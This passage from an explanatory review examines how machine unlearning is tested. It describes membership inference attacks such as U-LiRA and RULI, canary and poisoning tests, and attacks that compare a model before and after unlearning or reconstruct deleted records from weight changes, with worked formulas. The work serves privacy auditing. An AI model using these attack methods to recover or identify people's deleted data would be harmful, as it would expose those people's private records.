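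Before any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA did about equally well, with accuracies above 78 per cent. After SCRUB or the sparsity method, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent. U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing on these two methods was two to three times that of the population attack. For example, if the population attack scored 54 per cent, U-LiRA would score between 58 and 62 per cent. U-LiRA also did better against the other five methods.

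In the original models, photographs in the forget set generally had a lower loss than unseen ones, so even a shared threshold worked. SCRUB brings the forget set's overall error close to that of unseen photographs, which removes most of the difference that a shared threshold can use, but differences for individual photographs can remain. This is probably why the two attacks performed differently only after unlearning.

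These accuracies are averages. For each dog photograph, Hayes and colleagues also took 100 of the attacked models that had it in the forget set, and compared its average $p_{\text{member}}$ before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered the risk for a large share of the photographs, but retraining only the last block, without resetting it first, hardly changed anything. Every method raised the risk for some photographs, so people who asked for those to be removed would have been worse off. Unlearning also changed the risk for many photographs in the retain set. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the SCRUB experiment with cars and trucks instead of dogs, SCRUB again reduced the risk overall but left some photographs with a $p_{\text{member}}$ far above one half.

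A real attacker might also have to consider a third possibility, that the model trained on a photograph nobody asked to have removed. Hayes and colleagues added this possibility to the test, and the attack was no less accurate, because retained photographs were easy to recognise.

Better-trained models may leak less. To match earlier work on unlearning, Hayes and colleagues trained their models without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Partly for this reason, their models classified only 73 per cent of test images correctly, while the model that Carlini and colleagues used to illustrate LiRA reached 92 per cent. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success depends strongly on how much higher a model's loss is on test data than on training data, so models that overfit more should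 leak more. But both attacks were run on the same models, so overfitting does not explain why the population attack detected so much less leakage than U-LiRA.

### The experiment on a language model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch was out of the question, so Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned an existing one, Google's PaLM 2, on a small dataset. It had 1,000 ordinary prompts with high-quality responses, and 300 examples that they wrote or generated so that they could remove them later:

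- 100 strings of random letters and digits;
- 100 questions and answers with personal information, such as a named person's salary;
- 100 questions with false or malicious answers, one of which says that the moon consists of cheddar cheese and cardboard.

After 15 passes through the data, the model had memorised all 300 examples and completed each prompt with the expected response. Hayes and colleagues prepared 20 models with these examples and 20 without them. They unlearned one group of 100 examples at a time, using either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on the remaining data, and ran the attacks after each of ten passes. Half of the models served as shadow models, so each bell curve was fitted to only ten values.

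When fine-tuning on the remaining data was the unlearning method, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed near or above 80 per cent throughout for personal information and false answers. The population attack was far less successful and could have led a developer to conclude that the data was gone. For random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy fell sharply after the second pass, when the losses on the forgotten strings overlapped heavily with those of models that had never seen them. It then rose, and by the tenth pass the strings were as easy to identify as before any unlearning.

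The experiment is a demanding test because the model trained on each planted example 15 times and could reproduce it. A sentence that occurs once in a huge collection of web text might leave much less of a trace. But the comparison was unusually clean because the attacker compared the same strings in models that had and had not trained on them, so differences between two sets of text could not explain the result.

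### Why unlearning left some examples exposed

Stopping rules such as SCRUB's depend on the forget set's average error. Suppose a forget set contains two photographs, on which a retrained model would have losses of 0.2 and 1.8. If the unlearned model has a loss of 1.0 on both, its average loss matches the retrained model's, but its loss is 0.8 too high on the first photograph and 0.8 too low on the second. A per-example attack can detect both errors.

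A developer cannot simply run the method for longer, because examples reach their target loss, the loss a retrained model would have on them, at different times. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) tracked individual CIFAR-10 photographs while SCRUB was running and found that it unlearned them at different points and then overshot, so further training made the result worse for many of them. The study calls this the missing targets problem, because the developer does not know the targets and would have to retrain the model to measure them directly.

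Over-unlearning, also called overshooting, happened to the random strings in PaLM 2. After the second pass, the losses on these strings kept rising until they were higher than in models that had never seen them. They had originally been lower, and this reversal is why the attack's accuracy rose again.

How much a model leaks about an example also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models that all had the same photograph in the forget set and differed only in the order in which they processed the data. U-LiRA's average $p_{\text{member}}$ for the photograph was above 0.9, but it was below 0.6 for 20 of the models, and for 10 the attack wrongly classified the photograph as one the model had never trained on. Some variation is harmless, because retrained models vary too, and two wide distributions are harder to tell apart than two narrow ones. But a developer who tests only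 one model cannot tell whether the method protects a person or that model happened to leak little.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to fix the stopping problem for the random strings. They first measured each string's average log-probability in models that had not trained on it. During unlearning, they left a string out of the training batches whenever its log-probability fell below that average, and they stopped when more than half of the strings were below their averages. U-LiRA was still right more than 75 per cent of the time. Many strings became steadily less probable even after they had been left out, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. Hayes and colleagues call this attempt naive, and random strings resemble one another in a way that most personal records do not. The result therefore does not rule out a better method of this kind, but it shows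 that controlling each example separately is difficult when unlearning one example also changes the model's behaviour on the others.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, used a less fine-grained method. They divided forgotten images into those that the original model classified confidently and those near the boundary between classes, and gave each group a different target. On CIFAR-10, their unlearned model was almost equally accurate on forgotten images (82.25 per cent) and test images (82.08 per cent). Yet the U-LiRA attack had an AUC of 0.749, which means that, given one forgotten and one never-seen image, it scored the forgotten one higher about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That AUC was the best privacy result among the approximate methods in their comparison.

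### Whether a cheaper test would do

U-LiRA and the population attack ranked the methods in a similar order, but some other measures that need little compute are less useful for comparing methods. In their analysis of the 2023 competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared their per-example scores with the most common measure in the literature, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Several methods with similar differences in accuracy had very different per-example scores.

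A more basic objection is that U-LiRA assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker, who knows how the developer trained the model and removed the data, and has plenty of similar data. Hayes and colleagues accept that few real attackers have these advantages, but argue that papers on unlearning rarely specify which attacker a method should withstand, and that without such a threat model a test should come as close as possible to the best attack. The assumption about data also matters less than it seems. In the main experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the shadow models' training data overlapped with the target model's, but LiRA worked just as well without the overlap. A developer measuring a leak also has all the knowledge that U-LiRA requires. A high score shows that the information is still in the model, but not that an outsider could extract it.

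The cost of training so many models is a bigger obstacle. Carlini and colleagues needed only about six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 of them takes roughly a day on one machine. At the estimated cost of GPT-4, 256 training runs would come to more than $25 billion. In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) used a simple attack because a stronger one was impractical for large models and datasets. Population attacks are still in use. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) introduces one that sorts examples into retained, forgotten and unseen, and mentions a per-example version only as a possible extension.

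Other studies run U-LiRA with fewer shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) used three unlearned and three retrained models to test the removal of a whole class from CIFAR-10. With only three values, the true standard deviation of a bell curve could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, whereas with 128 values the estimate is probably within about 14 per cent of the truth. The attack's accuracy in that study still ranged from about 68 per cent against the best method to 98 per cent against the worst. An attack with few shadow models can therefore detect large leaks, but it would be a poor basis for declaring that a method has none.

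Another way to save computing is to use only shadow models that never trained on the example, and to check whether the model under test behaves unusually compared with them. The tester can train these in advance and does not have to run the unlearning method on each one. When Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA this way, the true-positive rate fell by at most a fifth at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Their version only looks for unusually high confidence. A test of unlearning would also have to look for unusually low confidence, or it would miss examples where the unlearning method had pushed confidence too low. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) also relies on shadow models that did not train on the example. In one experiment, it used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to help assess a different one with 7 billion.

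Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if testing a method takes more computing than retraining, there is little reason to use approximate unlearning. A developer could test a method thoroughly once and then apply it to many removal requests, but this requires strong evidence that the method works equally well on new forget sets. The researchers also found ways to test with less computing. The most careful version of their evaluation trained new models for each of 20 repetitions, and most of the versions that reused models gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. The version that used the least computing, which derived all the unlearned models from a single original model, underestimated one of the leading methods.

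### Methods reported to resist U-LiRA

Per-example attacks have not succeeded against every approximate method. Cadet and colleagues report that two of the 18 methods in their benchmark, both from the 2023 competition, resisted a population attack and U-LiRA. Masked small gradients, which came second, calculates how each weight would have to change to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. It resets the weights for which this change is smallest, then trains on the retain set, making smaller updates to the weights it did not reset. Convolution transpose, which came fifth, transposes the grids of weights in the network's image-processing layers, which disrupts what they compute, and then trains on the retain set.

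Masked small gradients and convolution transpose would plausibly do better than SCRUB. Neither directly trains the model to do badly on the forgotten examples, so they are less likely to overshoot. They damage the model and then repair it using only the retained data, which is somewhat like partial retraining. On average, masked small gradients was about 5 times as fast as full retraining and convolution transpose about 11 times as fast.

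For the U-LiRA test, Cadet and colleagues trained 64 ResNet models on CIFAR-10 and unlearned ten forget sets separately from each, producing 640 unlearned models per method. Each forget set was a random tenth of the training data, far larger than the 200 dog photographs used by Hayes and colleagues, which matters because many methods work better on large forget sets. Cadet and colleagues calculated the attack's accuracy for each image but reported only the average and standard deviation for each method. A few fully exposed images would barely affect either figure. They ran U-LiRA on only one dataset and one type of network, although their wider benchmark covered five datasets and two types of network.

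Privacy sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet model unlearned with masked small gradients classified only 38 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 55 per cent for a retrained model and 53 per cent for one unlearned with convolution transpose. The masked small gradients model still got a perfect privacy score under the population attack, because it did equally badly on forgotten and unseen images.

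Cadet and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may expose weaknesses in methods that pass today's tests. There is little other evidence on the two methods. Triantafillou and colleagues left convolution transpose, the competition's fifth-placed entry, out of their analysis because they could not reproduce it. The 2026 comparison by Li, Li and colleagues used U-LiRA on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, but included neither method.

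## Which data are tested and whose privacy is measured

Most tests of approximate unlearning draw the forget set at random, either from the whole training set or, as Hayes and colleagues did, from a single class. The model has hardly memorised most of these examples, so an attack will fail on them after almost any unlearning method, including one that does nothing. The choice of test data can therefore decide whether a method passes, even if the attack stays the same.

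### Testing the examples most at risk

To measure how rare vulnerable examples are, Naderloui and colleagues ran LiRA on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 images. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the attack identified 627 of them, or 2.5 per cent. For about two thirds of the images, it did little better than chance. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, it identified 10.3 per cent. A random forget set of 200 CIFAR-10 images would contain about five vulnerable ones, too few to change an average much.

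Naderloui and colleagues' testing framework, RULI, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, lets the attacker choose the examples. LiRA first identifies vulnerable images in ordinary models, and a per-example attack then tests whether unlearning protects them. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained 90 shadow models and compared several sets of images. The model trained on two thirds of each set and then unlearned half of those images. The attacker had to tell the unlearned images from those the model had never trained on. The table gives the attack's accuracy, followed by its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The gradient ascent method includes some fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards.

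| Set of images | Images tested | SCRUB | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 random | All | 51.8%, 3% | 54.8%, 7% |
| 600 from one class | All | 57.0%, 1% | 55.3%, 3% |
| 600 vulnerable | All | 54.5%, 5% | 65.0%, 6% |
| 600 vulnerable, 600 safe | Safe | 50.0%, 0% | 54.2%, 0% |
| 600 vulnerable, 600 safe | Vulnerable | 68.3%, 8.5% | 68.5%, 22.8% |

SCRUB looks nearly perfect when the attack is tested on random images, but the same attack is right more than two thirds of the time on a mix of vulnerable and safe images. Each result comes from a single run, in which a 1 per cent false-positive rate allows only a couple of false positives, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

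Vulnerable images were harder to unlearn when the forget set also contained safe ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this happens because the methods process images in small batches and average the updates. If most images in a batch need little change, the averaged update may be too small for the few that need a lot. When they sorted the forget set so that each batch held images memorised to a similar degree, the attack's accuracy against SCRUB fell to 61 per cent and its true-positive rate to 3 per cent. To sort images this way, a developer would first have to estimate how strongly the model had memorised each one, which normally means training many models.

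In another experiment, they added vulnerable images to a random forget set and tested only vulnerable images, 250 that the model had unlearned and 250 that it had never seen. Against gradient ascent, RULI's true-positive rate was at least 20 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At those rates, an attacker could identify at least 50 of the 250 unlearned images while wrongly flagging two or three of the unseen ones. Across all the unlearning methods they tested on CIFAR-10, RULI's true-positive rate was on average about 12 times that of a population attack on the same images.

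Vulnerable images made up more than half of this forget set, far more than a developer would normally encounter. When Naderloui and colleagues reduced the share to 5 per cent, the attack on SCRUB still had a true-positive rate of 8.7 per cent.

They also fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, on 15,000 records from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models then unlearned chosen sequences of seven tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 60 shadow models, the attack identified up to 54 per cent of the unlearned sequences at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

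Testing the most vulnerable examples may exaggerate the overall danger. If 2.5 per cent of the people who request removal have vulnerable records, and an attack identifies 20 per cent of those, it exposes one person in 200. The people exposed may be those with the most unusual data, so *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) compares random forget sets with equally large sets containing the rarest personal information in the dataset. It argues that if the rare records leak much more, a favourable result on random records does not show that minorities' right to be forgotten has been respected.

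### Hiding membership and imitating retraining

Unlearning can also change how a model treats images it has never seen. Suppose a method makes a model less confident about every dog by the same amount. An outsider might be unable to tell forgotten dogs from never-seen ones, but a developer with a retrained model for comparison would notice the drop. RULI measures these two things separately. With $\varphi$ as the model's rescaled confidence in the correct label for an example $x$, the two likelihood ratios are

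$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\varphi \mid \text{trained on } x \text{, then unlearned it})}{p(\varphi \mid \text{never trained on } x \text{, but unlearned other data})}$$

$$\Psi = \frac{p(\varphi \mid \text{trained on } x \text{, then unlearned it})}{p(\varphi \mid \text{retrained without } x)}$$

The first ratio tests privacy, and the second tests what Naderloui and colleagues call efficacy, meaning how closely the method imitates retraining. U-LiRA uses a single ratio for both. It takes its "never trained on" values from retrained models, but the model under attack has been through unlearning even when $x$ was not in its training data. Naderloui and colleagues plotted the confidences for a sample of images and found that they clearly differed between the two kinds of model.

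In ten runs on vulnerable images, the sparsity method mostly hid which images it had removed, but the resulting model was easy to tell from a retrained one. The privacy attack averaged 54.4 per cent accuracy, with a true-positive rate of 1.4 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The efficacy attack averaged 81.1 per cent accuracy, with a true-positive rate of 23.3 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

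Naderloui and colleagues also checked whether RULI found more leakage than U-LiRA because of its new attack or its new choice of images. Against SCRUB, their own version of U-LiRA had a true-positive rate of 1.1 per cent on random images from one class and 8.6 per cent on vulnerable images, while RULI's rates were 1.7 and 11.8 per cent. Against the sparsity method, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable images. Most of the increase therefore came from the choice of images, which was also the main reason U-LiRA's original tests underestimated leakage.

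### Planting examples whose effects are known

Testers can also place artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data to see whether traces of them can be found later. Hayes and colleagues used random strings and invented salaries as canaries in PaLM 2. Because nothing else in the training data contains the same string, a model that can complete it must have learned it from the canary.

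Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, planted false labels. Their interclass confusion test has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of images from two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swap their labels.
2. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the mislabelled images.
3. Unlearn the mislabelled images.
4. Count how often the model still mistakes cats for dogs and dogs for cats, both on those images and on new ones.

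Mistakes on the mislabelled images indicate memorisation, while mistakes on new images show that the model has generalised from the false labels. Only the forget set contains swapped labels, so no model trained without it would learn this confusion, whatever the training recipe. The test therefore avoids Goel and colleagues' objection to comparing an unlearned model with a single retrained one. Because cats and dogs look alike, a tester still has to allow for some ordinary mistakes.

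Goel and colleagues found that methods that change only the last layer remove little of the information about the forget set. They also point out that unlearning can require a model to learn something new. If half of all the cats and dogs have swapped labels, the labels carry no information, so the model will be right about new cats and dogs only about half the time. Once the mislabelled half is removed, every remaining label is correct, and a retrained model would do much better, which a method that only erases information cannot match.

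Kurmanji and colleagues later used the same test on SCRUB. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) varied the number of swapped labels. Swapping the fewest labels had no significant effect on results for new images, but the unlearned models still mislabelled the images they had trained on, which a test using only new images would have missed.

Poisoned data, which someone has altered to make a model misbehave later, provide a similar test. Pawelczyk and colleagues applied it to unlearning in 2024. The tester trains a model on the poisoned examples, puts all of them in the forget set and checks whether the misbehaviour persists after unlearning. A model retrained without them would not misbehave in this way. In some attacks, such as Witches' Brew, the altered images keep their correct labels. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that earlier work had found strong poisons of this kind difficult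 to remove.

Poisoning may reveal influence that membership inference misses, because many examples can together change a model's behaviour even if the model has memorised none of them strongly. If a poison's effect survives unlearning, the method has failed to remove that influence. But people design poisons to have a large effect, so an ordinary person's record might not leave a comparable trace.

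### People who did not ask for deletion

Unlearning can also affect the privacy of people whose data stay in the model. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on retained dog photographs before and after unlearning. The attack did better after unlearning on nearly 70 per cent of the photographs with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with fine-tuning on the retain set, and on more than half with SCRUB and the sparsity method. They think that extra training on the retained data makes the model overfit to them, and suggest doing this training with differential privacy.

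These percentages count every increase, however small, so they do not measure how many people became newly identifiable. If unlearning moved each photograph's risk up or down at random, about half of the risks would rise, so the NegGrad+ result is much stronger evidence of harm than a figure just above one half.

Even perfect unlearning can make some of the remaining examples more exposed. In 2022 Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described a "privacy onion effect". They scored each training example by how well LiRA could identify it, removed the most exposed ones and trained again. Some examples that had been safe then became exposed, like the next layer of an onion. A plausible explanation is that a model memorises an example more or less strongly depending on the rest of the data. If a dataset contains three photographs of cars from underneath, the model can learn what they have in common.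 If two are removed, it may have to memorise the third. To guard against this effect, Naderloui and colleagues left 100 vulnerable images in the training data when they unlearned the others.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* looks for the same effect in the retained data as a whole, using an attack called TC-UMIA. The attacker queries the model before and after unlearning and records the probability each version gives to an example's correct label. These probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.96 for a retained image, 0.95 and 0.70 for a forgotten one, and 0.60 and 0.61 for one the model never saw. Their difference helps to pick out the forgotten image, and their sum helps to separate the retained image from the unseen one. The attacker trains a small neural network on the outputs of similar shadow models to sort examples into the three groups.

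In tests with three image datasets and five unlearning methods, TC-UMIA sorted between 57 and 96 per cent of the examples correctly, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. It worked best on models that overfitted. On CIFAR-10, it sorted about 53 per cent correctly when both versions of the model overfitted heavily, but 38 per cent when neither did.

The study also ran an older population attack, ML-Leaks, on the retained data alone. ML-Leaks correctly labelled about 80 per cent of retained images as training data for the original CIFAR-10 model, and more than 90 per cent for the model fully retrained without the forget set. Residual memorisation cannot explain this increase, because the retrained model was never trained on the forget set. However, the measure does not count images wrongly labelled as training data, so an attack that labelled every image as training data would score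 100 per cent. The gap in accuracy between retained and other data also grew, which is separate evidence of a real effect.

A tester should therefore compare the unlearned model with both the original and a retrained model to find out whether unlearning harms people whose data remain in the training set. Hayes and colleagues reported only the comparison with the original. But their forget sets contained just 200 of the 25,000 training images, so the onion effect alone probably does not explain the result for NegGrad+.

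Unlearning can also damage what a model learned from people who did not request removal. Naderloui and colleagues found that a retrained model was 96 per cent accurate on vulnerable CIFAR-10 images that were meant to be retained, while models unlearned with four approximate methods averaged 65 per cent.

### Deleting a whole class

Sometimes the forget set is an entire class, such as all the photographs of one person in a face-recognition system. Naderloui and colleagues excluded this case because membership inference does not suit it. If all the forgotten images show automobiles and the others do not, an attacker can separate them without querying the model. Researchers have often checked instead whether the model's accuracy on the forgotten class is zero, as it would be for a model that never learned it.

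However, a model retrained without a class makes particular mistakes on that class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained models on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that these models usually labelled automobiles as trucks. Their class membership inference attack (CMIA) checks whether an unlearned model does the same.

The attacker records the model's score for "truck" on each test image and trains a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes by this score, then applies it to automobiles and counts how many pass as trucks. The attacker chooses "truck" beforehand by trying every remaining class on a few retrained models and picking the one that the forgotten images most often pass as.

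Retrained models classified 90.1 per cent of automobiles as trucks. The figure was 9.7 per cent after SCRUB and 6.5 per cent after SalUn, a method that adjusts the weights most relevant to the forget set. Both methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, so they would have passed the usual check. Fine-tuning on the retain set came closest to retraining among the existing methods, at 76.7 per cent.

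Such a gap shows that the model was once trained on automobiles, but not that it still stores what it learned about them. The original model presumably gave automobiles a small probability of being trucks, and SCRUB pushes the model away from all its original outputs on the forget set. The low truck scores may therefore be a side effect of unlearning too aggressively.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also devised a method, TREW, that imitates the mistakes of a retrained model. It fine-tunes the model so that its answers on the forgotten class approach

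$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_y}$$

for every remaining class $y$, and zero for the forgotten class. Here $p$ is the original model's probability, $s_y$ measures how similar class $y$ is to the forgotten one, and β, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the method favours similar classes. After TREW, 83.6 per cent of automobiles passed as trucks. But U-LiRA, with only three shadow models of each kind, could still tell the method's results from retraining 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as for SCRUB (72 per cent).

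In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested whether someone with the unlearned model's weights could restore a deleted class without using any images. An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and its final layer uses them to assign a class. Dehghani and colleagues generated random features and had the final layer classify them. They kept the most confident answers as examples of the remaining classes and relabelled the least confident ones, which probably lie near the boundaries between classes, as the forgotten class. Then they retrained only the final layer on these artificial examples and tested the model on real images.

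The table shows the average accuracy on the forgotten class after this retraining. Before the retraining, accuracy was below 4 per cent in every case. DELETE and Bad Teacher are two other approximate methods.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
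| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

Even a model retrained without the forgotten class came to recognise about a third of that class's CIFAR-10 images. Features learned from trucks and other objects evidently help a model recognise automobiles too. Dehghani and colleagues therefore treat only recovery beyond that of the retrained model as evidence that something specific to the class remains. They add that even this does not prove the unlearned model memorised the actual training images.

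By that standard, DELETE left a great deal behind on CIFAR-10 but, on average, nothing detectable on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB did no worse than retraining, although CMIA had easily distinguished the two. On CIFAR-100, the deleted classes were much easier to restore after SCRUB than after retraining.

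## What the attacker can see

Most of the attacks described so far query only the unlearned model. Real attackers may have more to work with, and three kinds of access matter most:

- Queries to the unlearned model alone. The attacker submits inputs and receives a bare label, a confidence score or a probability for every class.
- Queries to the versions before and after unlearning. The attacker can submit the same input to both, or has kept the old version's answers.
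- Possession of the weights, either of the unlearned model or of both versions. The attacker can then run any query, compute gradients and train the model further, which may bring back information that ordinary queries do not reach.

A claim that unlearning protects privacy has no definite meaning unless it specifies what the attacker can see. When unlearning matches retraining exactly, an attacker who has only the new model can do no better than guess whether the deleted example was ever in the training data, even with access to the weights. But the formal standard does not cover an attacker who also has the old model, which was trained on that example. Even retraining from scratch, which meets the standard with ε = 0, can fail to protect privacy against that attacker.

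### Comparing the model before and after

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed how much a second version can add. Their attacker has a candidate record and wants to know whether the developer deleted it:

1. Gather similar data and train a shadow model on part of it.
2. Remove one record and retrain. Repeat this for many records.
3. Query the old and new shadow models with each removed record, and label the pair of outputs "deleted". Do the same with records that neither model trained on, and label those pairs "never used".
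4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using either both outputs or the difference between them.
5. Query the real model with the candidate before and after the update, and pass the two outputs to the classifier.

Suppose a hospital's model gives the correct diagnosis for both Ann and Ben with a confidence of 0.86. After an update, its confidence is 0.71 for Ann and 0.85 for Ben. Records that the model never trained on often score between 0.6 and 0.9, so neither version reveals much by itself, but comparing them can reveal more. If an update normally shifts the confidence on an unused record by about 0.02, Ann's drop of 0.15 strongly suggests that the hospital deleted her record, and so that she had been a patient. If chance differences between training runs often cause shifts of 0.15, the drop means little.

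Chen and colleagues ran the attack on models they had fully retrained after deleting one record. The table compares the attack's AUC with that of an ordinary membership inference attack on the original model, where guessing would give 0.5 for either attack.

| Data | Model | Original model only | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult (income) | Small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
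| Insta-NY | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small image network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The decision tree hardly overfitted, and the ordinary attack did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing one record can change the tree's structure, which makes the deletion easy to notice. The attack that uses both versions of the model barely worked on the digit classifier and on the small network trained on income data, so access to two versions does not always expose a deleted record.

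The leak also shrinks when several deletions happen together. With logistic regression on Insta-NY, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the developer removed 0.2 per cent of the training data at once. Publishing only the model's highest confidence value barely helped, but publishing only the predicted label lowered the AUC to about 0.55, because one deletion seldom changes a label. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a later attack that detects deletions from labels alone, so this protection may not last.

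The attacker may also be someone who requested a deletion. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who has their own data removed, compares the two versions and tries to find out whose data remain. They measure what the second view adds by mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. If $M$ records whether an example is in the retain set, and $s_o$ and $s_u$ are the outputs of the original and unlearned models, the gain over seeing the original alone is

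$$I(M; s_o, s_u) - I(M; s_o) = I(M; s_u \mid s_o)$$

An attacker's gain from seeing the unlearned model as well as the original is never negative, since the attacker can always ignore the second model. The gain is positive if the unlearned model's output contains any information about membership that the original's did not. Xue and colleagues found that unlearning tends to change predictions less for retained images, which the model has memorised, than for images it has never seen. The effect may be small when only one record is removed. Chen and colleagues obtained an AUC below 0.6 for the remaining records in such a test.

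### Recovering the deleted data

A membership attack requires the attacker to have the record already. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker works out what the record contained. Bertran, Tang and colleagues did this for linear regression in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Linear regression is one of the simplest models and predicts a number from a weighted sum of a person's features.

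Let $X$ be the table of everyone's features, $Y$ the list of their true values, and $C = X^\top X + \lambda I$, where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The original weights $\beta^+$ satisfy $C\beta^+ = X^\top Y$. Deleting a person with features $x$ and true value $y$ removes that person's terms from both sides, so the retrained weights $\beta^-$ satisfy

$$(C - xx^\top)\,\beta^- = X^\top Y - xy$$

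Subtracting this from the first equation gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x^\top\beta^-)\,x$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted person. The left-hand side is therefore a scaled copy of the person's features. Linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, which reveals the scale. If the left-hand side is (0.5, 20), with the constant first and age second, dividing by 0.5 gives (1, 40), so the deleted person was 40 years old.

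The attacker does not know $C$, which depends on private data, but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly on US census income data. LiRA, run with 64 shadow models on only one of these models, did little better than guessing. Bertran and colleagues also recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a simple classifier built on 4,096 fixed random features. In every case, they deleted only one example and fully retrained the model.

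No such exact formula exists for neural networks. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the difference between the old and new weights as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient, the direction in which training on that image would move the weights. They start from an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels until its gradient points the same way, with a penalty that favours smooth images.

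This worked well against an approximate method that unlearns in a single gradient step, where the change in the weights almost directly records the gradient. It mostly failed against retraining, because random differences between training runs were much larger than the effect of one image. It did recover recognisable images from some retrained models, but only when the training set had just 4 to 16 images.

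An attacker who can only query the model before and after unlearning can still learn what kind of data the developer removed. Hu and colleagues created ten artificial inputs per class that the original model classified with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, then checked which class lost the most confidence after unlearning. Their image dataset had ten classes, with about 50 private training images in each, and they deleted data from one class at a time. When they deleted the whole class, the attack identified it in all ten cases for the approximate method and in nine for retraining. When they deleted only a tenth of the class, the attack succeeded in nine cases for the approximate method and three for retraining.

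Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, try to identify a deleted class from the unlearned model alone. For each class, they use the model's weights to search for an input that maximises the model's confidence in that class. If the search finds no input that the model confidently labels "automobile", the developer probably deleted that class. Across four image datasets and five unlearning methods, including retraining, this attack correctly identified about 98 per cent of classes as deleted or retained.

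The query-only version of Zheng and colleagues' attack reached about 78 per cent accuracy. They compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but when one class in ten is missing, answering "retained" every time scores 90 per cent. The query-only result is therefore weak evidence of a leak, while the result with access to the weights is well above that baseline. A retrained model can reveal the missing class because it never learned to recognise that class, so this leak is not a sign of residual memorisation.

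### An audit and two attacks on language models

In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Du, Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of access on the same methods. They fine-tuned two language models, Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b, to guess a writer's age group or income level from comments that AI agents had written.

U-LiRA+, the audit by Du and colleagues, uses only the unlearned model. Ordinary comments are so similar that a model may treat an unseen one as if it had trained on it. An attack then has little to detect, even before unlearning. They therefore gave the test comments false labels, which a model is unlikely to predict unless it trained on those comments. They unlearned half of the mislabelled comments, left the other half out of training, and ran U-LiRA to tell the two groups apart.

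In one test on OPT-1.3b, gradient ascent seemed to work well under U-LiRA, with the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent falling from 21.01 to 1.63 per cent. Under U-LiRA+ the rate was still 17.23 per cent after unlearning, and Du and colleagues report that in some settings an attacker could identify more than 70 per cent of the unlearned texts. Retraining removed the traces, so the attack did detect residual memorisation here. But much of the increase comes from the choice of examples, as with the vulnerable photographs in RULI. For an ordinary comment with a correct label, 1.63 per cent may be about right.

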